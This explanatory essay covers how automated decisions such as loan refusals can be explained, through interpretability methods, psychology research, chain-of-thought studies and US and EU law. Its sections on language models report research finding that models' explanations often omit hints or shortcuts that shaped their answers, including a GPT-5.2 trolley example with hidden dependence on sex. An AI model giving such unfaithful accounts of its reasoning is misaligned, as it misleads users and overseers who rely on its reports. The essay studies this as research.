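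They also argue that explanations help users predict how a model will respond to a change, and cite an experiment in which this happened. Such results are useful for a particular system and task, but the impossibility theorems for feature attribution show that they do not hold for every model.

Another argument is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, since doctors often give reasons that do not match how they reached a diagnosis, and patients still rely on those reasons. But a hospital can sometimes replace a black-box model with an interpretable one, and it has no similar option with a doctor's thinking. If the interpretable model is just as accurate, the comparison with doctors gives no reason to prefer the black box.

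The defence is weakest for people who have to act on an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about his own role. They think the lack of money is still a good justification, but concede that it is a poor guide to action, since he would say no even if the money were available. Our applicant would be in the same position if she paid off her card and the bank refused her again for a reason it had never mentioned.

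Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations". These cover how a company designed its system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the people who would use it. A hospital can add the system's test results and known weaknesses. This seems right, but most of the justification for relying on the system then comes from the added information. A doctor who knows that a system finds 95% of lesions in patients like hers has good reason to take its output seriously, even without a heat map.

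### Tracing the calculation inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the process inside a model that is too large for a person to read. Afroogh and colleagues define it as an attempt to identify how a network's components work together to implement algorithms and produce predictions. This research requires access to the network's internals, whereas LIME and SHAP can work from its inputs and outputs alone.

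A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the first network's activity with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical form. The researchers then calculate how strongly each active unit influences later ones and draw the strongest connections as a graph. Because the graph partly describes the second network rather than the original, they test it by changing the original network's activity and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

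In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies this method to one of its Claude models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed activity for "Texas" as a step between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This change in the answer is much stronger evidence that the model used an intermediate step than a plausible explanation would be.

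As of early 2025, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It could take a person hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words. A lender that wanted to explain thousands of decisions a week would need a far faster and more complete method.

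Even a perfect trace might not help the applicant. It might be several thousand lines like "unit 20,417 in layer 9 raised unit 3,388 in layer 14." Someone could translate it by naming the units and keeping the ten most important steps, but the names would be a researcher's interpretation, and the applicant would again depend on someone else's choice of what to leave out. A full trace is more useful to an auditor, who could use it to check whether a short explanation is true.

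### What only records can answer

Suppose two banks use the same model f, and our applicant sends both of them the same details x. The model gives her a score of 0.61 at both banks. One lends her the money because its threshold is 0.60, and the other refuses because its threshold is 0.70. Any explanation of the score that depends only on f and x, whether a SHAP chart or a complete trace of the network, will be identical at both banks, so it can't explain why their decisions differ. A counterfactual explanation of the decision would reflect the threshold, but not who set it or why.

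You can answer questions like that only from the bank's records. The entries below are invented examples of what a lender could write down.

| Question | What the records might show |
| --- | --- |
| What does the model predict? | It counts anyone who was ever 90 days late as a bad borrower, even if they later repaid in full. |
| What data did the bank use? | Only people it had lent to. Nobody knows how the applicants it refused would have done. |
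| Why is the threshold 0.70? | It was 0.60 until March, when a committee raised it to reduce losses. |
| Could anyone overrule the score? | Loan officers may approve scores from 0.60 to 0.70 if they give a written reason. Nobody looked at her file. |
| Did the bank try a simpler model? | Yes. It was half a point less accurate, and the bank rejected it. |

From these answers, the applicant learns that she would have got the loan in February and that a loan officer could still approve it. The bank's definition may also have hurt her chances, if people like her often pay late but do pay. She doesn't need to understand the model to learn any of this. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the bank to disclose the information in the last row.

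Leonelli would build such records into the system. In his design for deciding who is eligible for benefits, a language model reads the documents, but the conclusion comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables, such as income and residency, with explicit probabilities for how they depend on one another. Experts or officials choose the variables, and the system records who may change them and how it will notify the people affected. A claimant could then challenge a particular variable or link, and a successful challenge could lead to a revision. Leonelli acknowledges that the least certain part is translating ordinary language into the network's variables. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network may calculate correctly from the wrong income.

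Records of the process do not show which of the applicant's 300 features mattered, so she would still need a counterfactual to find out what to change. The bank also writes the records itself, and they may not match what the system does. For example, the committee's minutes may give a threshold of 0.65 while the software still applies 0.70, so an auditor has to compare the documents with the system's behavior.

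## Can people and language models say why they decided as they did?

A bank's records may show that a loan officer could have overruled a score, but they can't show why he left it alone. The applicant can ask him, or ask the language model if the bank has replaced him with one. Experiments on people suggest that the loan officer's answer could be sincere and fluent but wrong. Language models can also give convincing reasons that leave out what changed their answers.

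### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for a reason. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

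In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

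People also name causes that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The other students saw the passage afterwards and predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group had reported.

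Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own thinking. These judgements are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who refuses someone with no income will probably give the real reason. If he refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent, he may cite her card debt and believe that was his reason.

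The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A student who named Tide may have thought of it mainly because of his mother, with the word pair only tipping the balance. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also leave open whether people could do better if someone coached them or interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

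In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photo, then asked why the person had chosen it.

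Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included swaps reported in a later interview. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that these interviews confirmed the effect was real, and that people had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) describes a similar trick with jam and tea, in which people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

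Some reasons could only have come from the wrong photo, as when someone who chose a blonde woman praises dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the wrong photo looks solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others, so a listener couldn't use confidence or detail to tell a real reason from an invented one.

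### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) uses evidence about the limits of human self-knowledge to argue that people hold machines to a double standard. It criticises a House of Lords committee that wanted a "full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Judges don't meet that standard, because they can state how much weight each factor had in a sentence but not what went on in their brains to produce those weights. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

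According to Zerilli and colleagues, we normally want people to give practical reasons for what they do. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, knowing that she is saving for a house is enough, and a description of her neurons would not help. They think post hoc methods can provide something similar for a machine by reporting how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* disputes the comparison. It argues that a reason like Mary's depends on her beliefs and concerns, and that a black-box model has no recognisable ones, so these reports are better treated as accounts of causes.

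The double standard may rest partly on a mistake. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But critics of Zerilli and colleagues have given reasons for a higher standard that do not depend on this mistake.

One difference is that giving a reason can change how a person decides later. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If her next decisions contradict this, people will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has an incentive to act on her stated reason even if it was not her original one. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the model it explains. If it attributes a decision to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity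 until someone corrects it.

Peters finds support for this in later choice-blindness studies. When participants saw the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had mistakenly defended. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and the change in their views was still there a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the false answer.

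Giving a reason for a decision can make a person's later decisions more predictable, but this helps future applicants more than the one who has just been refused, because it doesn't change what caused her refusal. A bank can also commit itself to the reasons it gives for a model's decisions, by testing the model against them and withdrawing it if they don't match. Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent. He knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

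Another argument concerns the institutions around a decision. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* compares regulators to a solicitor. Her clients often accept her advice without hearing all the reasons for it, but she must be ready to justify it if they ask. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that outsiders can often explain a human decision from the social norms behind it, even if the person who made it cannot.

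Zerilli and colleagues reply that rights of appeal are limited, and that groups are easily satisfied. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", although this explained almost nothing. But a reviewer can read the loan file, compare it with similar cases and reverse the refusal without relying on the loan officer's explanation. A bank could have a model's decisions reviewed in the same way. The argument they are answering is therefore a good reason to keep human review when a machine takes over, but it does not show that the machine must be easier to understand than a person.

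The remaining objection is that opacity may hide different mistakes in AI than in people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are. But the hidden part of human decision-making is much the same from person to person, and we have long experience of it, whereas AI systems are more varied and change faster. An auditor knows the usual forms of human prejudice, but a model may disadvantage the same people in new ways.

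A model's mistakes also repeat on a larger scale. Suppose a loan officer handles 500 applications a year and unfairly marks down everyone from one district. An applicant from that district might do better with another officer. If a model that handles 100,000 applications has the same fault, she will meet it at every branch. Zerilli and colleagues point out that some human decisions, such as those of a supreme court, also affect millions of people. In their view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. This principle is fair, but it also means the bank should give a fuller account of the model than of the loan officer.

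There is also a practical reason to ask for more from a machine. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people because someone who has already made a choice can't make it again from a fresh start. But a bank can run its model on an application, then run it again with one detail changed. It's reasonable to require this test of a machine even though it would be impossible with a person, especially if the test is easy to run.

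### Asking a language model

A credit model returns only a number, but a language model can also answer questions about its output. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend a decision. The model can write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the recommendation, and it can write an explanation afterwards if asked.

A language model generates text piece by piece, and what it has already written affects what comes next. A chain of thought written before a recommendation can therefore help to produce it, like working out a sum on paper. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the recommendation.

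Even a chain of thought may have little to do with the answer. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers cut chains short and the models often still gave the same answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish *causal* faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the text, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what led to the answer. A chain of thought could be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For instance, it might discuss the applicant's income and debts, which both affected the recommendation, but leave out her postcode, which affected it more.

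Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced calculations inside a Claude model and found that its explanation of a sum didn't match how it had calculated it. The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimated roughly how large the sum was, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

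That method gives the right answer, so nobody could have found the mismatch by checking the arithmetic. The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, while training had produced a different way of adding. This is one example from an older model, and it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

### Planted hints

Tracing is slow, so researchers more often introduce an influence and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way. In one version, they gave the model sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The chains of thought contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the cues.

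Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to write long chains of thought, asking each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most of these cases, then, the chain of thought left out something that had affected the answer.

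*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to more model families and found that results varied widely. In every family, models were less likely to mention hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. They also mentioned hints more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer. If a bank showed an applicant only the final answer, she would probably see the less complete account.

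Hint tests work only if the hint changes the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens less often as models improve, so the tests reveal less about newer ones. They quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A planted hint is also an unusual influence, so a model that fails to mention one might still describe accurately how it used an applicant's income.

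### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test ordinary influences instead, by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a language model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the decision, but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient. Then it predicts again with the explanation in front of it. The score is

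NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, the share of the predictor's mistakes that explanations remove. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A negative score means the explanations made its predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as predictors.

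Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an average NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations. But NSG varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, the highest possible score was 77.8%, so this randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

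Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. The men died both times, although the explanation had not mentioned sex.

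Most of the misleading explanations did not fit the pattern of hidden bias that example suggests. In the income data, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, which also matters for a loan applicant.

An explanation could help the predictor because it is sensible, even if the model has no special knowledge of its own decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

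| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks. But the outsiders' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that any capable model could supply. Similarly, in the Updike study, students who had not read the passage gave much the same account of its effect as those who had.

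These are average results for models that had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided. The explanations improved predictions more often than they worsened them, so a model's explanation is worth reading. But even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. An applicant who receives only one explanation can't tell whether it is misleading.

### Can training make explanations more faithful?

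Training a model to give right answers does not reliably make it disclose what influenced them. In Anthropic's hint study, such training at first made the model mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also finds that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can teach it to use a shortcut without mentioning it. Changing the training made the shortcut more visible in the chain of thought.

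Cheah and colleagues directly rewarded a model for faithful explanations. One question asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the researchers inserted the word "secretly" before "stayed late". A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changes the model's answer, for example from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same. The model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation followed this rule and 0 when it did not. In other questions, the researchers inserted an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

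The measure was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. After training with opinions, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3 8B, also a small model. After training with single words, it reached 0.536 and 0.404. Half of the insertions in the test had changed the answer. If the model also mentioned half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that it correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

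The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets, but hardly at all to other kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions after training with single words, and Qwen showed no similar gain. A model could therefore learn to mention a teacher's opinion but still leave out an applicant's postcode, even if it influenced the decision.

Cheah and colleagues also trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became much better at that task, but their explanations still often left out influences that the copies could detect.

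The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions changed the models' answers, and they did not update these labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have shifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score by more than the explanations had improved.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a failure with a different reward, given to models whose decisions depended more on their reasoning text, as measured by altering that text. But a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content, and the model's faithfulness did not measurably improve. When the researchers repeated the training three times with a reward for accuracy alone, the results differed more between these runs than between the two rewards. A gain from a single training run is therefore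 weak evidence that a new reward works.

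## What explanation do due process and the law require?

A bank can often explain why it refused a loan, but the law determines whether it has to and what it must tell the applicant. Some of the oldest legal requirements to explain a decision come from due process, the principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The state has to tell the person what it intends to do (notice) and why (reasons). The person must then have a chance to reply at a hearing before a decision-maker who has no stake in the result.

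In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron described how automation makes each part harder to provide. An agency's computer may send a family a letter ending its food benefits without citing the rule it applied, so the family doesn't know what to dispute. Staff can't supply the reason if the program kept no record of its steps. At the hearing, the family would need an expert to find a fault in the program, and hiring one could cost more than the benefits are worth. The hearing officer may also trust the computer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

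One of Citron's examples is a system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to decide who qualified for public benefits. Programmers turned the state's rules into code and got more than 900 of them wrong. One faulty rule applied income limits that did not exist in law, so the system denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer.

Explaining the outcome would not have exposed this mistake. "Your income is above the limit" was a true account of the program's decision, and a patient who earned that much had no reason to doubt it. She needed to know which legal rule the program was supposed to apply, so that someone could look it up and find no such limit. Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how much they relied on the computer.

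Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts have decided how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake that a further safeguard would prevent, and the government's interest, including the safeguard's cost. Citron pointed out that this test can go wrong for software if a court looks at one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine a program. That is far more than one family's $2,000 claim, but if the program has made the same mistake about 1,000 families, the examination protects claims worth $2 million.

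### Two secret scores in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had consulted his COMPAS score, which put him at high risk of reoffending. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, neither Loomis nor the court could see how it weighed his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for it.

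The court did set conditions. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the score rests on data about groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

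The warnings encourage judges to be careful, but they can't identify the cases in which the score is wrong. The requirement of independent reasons is also hard to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" may sincerely give other reasons for a sentence that the score influenced. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the stockings, although it had affected their choices.

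A year later, teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The software company kept its equations and code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct and let their claim about unfair procedure go ahead. He dismissed a separate claim that using such scores at all was irrational.

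The judge did not order the company to publish its formula. In his view, if a public agency violates due process by basing such decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the company keep its formula secret. The case ended without a final judgment because the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

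The two courts disagreed in effect about what a person must be able to check. Loomis needed to check only the inputs, because the score was meant to be one consideration among several, but the teachers needed to check the calculation, because their jobs could depend on it. A SHAP chart would not have helped the teachers much, because it divides up whatever score a program produces, even a miscalculated one.

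### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

In the United States, constitutional due process binds public bodies, so an applicant could not invoke it against a private bank. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people nevertheless have a moral claim to an explanation. She bases this claim on informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to represent your interests to the people who decide about you, with the information you need to do it well.

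Self-advocacy concerns both the future and the past. Our applicant can plan her next application if she knows how the bank treats card debt, and knowing how it treated her last application lets her point out a mistake and hold someone responsible for it. The argument is strongest for institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as the labour market and the legal system. Vredenburgh thinks people in this position need to know which rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules. For our applicant, that would include why the bank requires a score of 0.70.

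Some philosophers think reliability matters more than explanation. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used effective treatments long before anyone knew how they worked, so it would be odd to reject an accurate system only because nobody can explain it.

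But reliability describes a model's decisions overall, and the applicant is asking about her own. A model that is right about 95% of 100,000 applicants is still wrong about 5,000. If the bank refused one of them because it had recorded someone else's card debt as hers, the 95% figure would give her no way to discover the error.

Another objection is that good institutions could protect people without explaining anything to them. A regulator could test the models, and an ombudsman could reopen doubtful cases. This would also be fairer in one respect, since people with time, education and a lawyer benefit more from explanations than others do. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

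Regulators would catch many faults that applicants would miss. But a regulator who samples loan files can't tell that a card balance belongs to someone else, while the applicant would see the mistake immediately. So even with good institutions, she has a strong claim to know which facts the bank used and what it used them for. Her claim to know how a complex model combined those facts is weaker, because it depends on what an explanation would cost and whether she could use it.

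### The dispute over the GDPR

European law on automated decisions began by restricting them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for a decision that assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

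Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When companies rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, which resembles a hearing. An employee who approves every score without thinking about it doesn't count as human involvement.

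It was less clear whether companies also had to give reasons. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. The explicit reference to an explanation of the decision is in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Article 15 does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and her colleagues read this as a general description of the system. On that reading, the bank could send every applicant the same description without telling our applicant why it refused her.

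Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. In 2025, *The Right to Explanation*, a law article that shares Vredenburgh's title, still described the existence of a true right under the GDPR as contested.

Meanwhile the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had extended Article 22 to more decisions. In December 2023 it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Before this, an agency could argue that it only produced a number and left the decision to the lender. If the lender followed the number without knowing how the agency had calculated it, the applicant had nobody to ask for an explanation.

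### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court addressed the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least a sufficient statement of why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the company should do in practice.

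The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post that reviews the case, adds that this right covers the specific decision and applies even if the processing is highly complex.

Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither would be a concise and intelligible explanation. A customer who received a file of several million weights, for example, would learn nothing about her 10-euro contract.

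The Court suggested, without setting a template, that companies could tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender might tell our applicant that she would have got the loan if she had paid off her credit card.

So the judgment requires an account of the process, and an account of the outcome is one possible way to provide part of it. A weighted sum that LIME fitted after the decision is not the procedure the bank applied. A counterfactual does come from the bank's own model, but it covers only the data it changes, so the applicant would still need to know what other data the bank used.

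The Court's middle course may be hard to follow with a large neural network. The bank needs a true description of the calculation at a higher level, and can't recite the calculation itself or substitute a convenient story. For some models, nobody has such a description. A bank using one of these models could have trouble complying at all, which gives it a legal reason to prefer an interpretable model.

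Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, a procedure that did not exist in Loomis. A national law may not impose a blanket ban on access that would endanger a trade secret.

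Rijo reports that an Austrian court has since applied the ruling, ordering a credit agency in May 2025 to provide the required information within four weeks. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, concludes from the judgment that if the explanation is meant to help people use their other rights, it has to contain enough for them to recognise that a company may have broken the law.

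### Credit and high-risk AI

Two newer EU laws also contain rights to an explanation. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers credit checks. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, lists credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and eligibility for public benefits among the uses covered.

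| | GDPR, Article 15 | Credit directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The decision relies on a listed high-risk system, has significant effects, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
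| Account of the process | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data they used | The logic and risks of the automated processing | The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure |
| Account of the outcome | Where appropriate, how different data would have changed the result | The effects of the processing on the decision | The main elements of the decision |
| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect yet |

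The directive could matter most to our applicant. If a loan officer had studied her file carefully before refusing her, the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR gave her no right to an explanation. The directive gives her that right if the credit check involved automated processing. She may also ask for human intervention, express her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. This gives her reasons and something like a hearing, although the lender is hardly impartial when reviewing its own decision. Because this is a directive, she would rely on her country's law implementing it.

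According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the European Parliament added Article 86 during the negotiations, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's version contained it. Its drafters made it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could not avoid it by having a person look at the output. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed the difference, but Wendehorst and Dorffner still think Article 86 covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the decision.

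Paragraph 3 also limits the right to cases in which EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so a loan applicant with a claim under the GDPR or the credit directive would gain little from it. It would do more for a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after considering an AI system's ranking.

It is less certain what explanation that job applicant would receive. The article's wording requires the employer to explain what the AI system contributed and what the decision was based on. An employer might comply by telling her that software ranked 200 candidates, that the recruiter read the top 20 files, that she came 64th, and that lack of experience counted most against her. That would fairly describe the employer's procedure and give one reason for the outcome, but it would reveal very little about how the software ranked her 64th.

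### Did the 2026 amendment postpone Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main duties for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

The amendment does not postpone Article 86 by name. The new date covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Formally, then, people have had this right since August.

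Even so, the right probably has little effect before December 2027. Under a transitional rule in Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the high-risk duties begin falls under the act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a scoring system that a bank installed in 2024 and one that it installs next spring. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, also start late.

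A bank that received a request under Article 86 today would therefore have a good argument for refusing it. If it never changed its system significantly, it could use the same argument after December 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But none of these provisions mentions the right to an explanation, and a court might be reluctant to conclude that lawmakers left that right in force with nobody to apply it to.

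### The Uber fine

The best-known recent penalty under Article 22 had little to do with explaining a model. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms the amount newspapers reported. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human decision. The software blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and permanently for persistently low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

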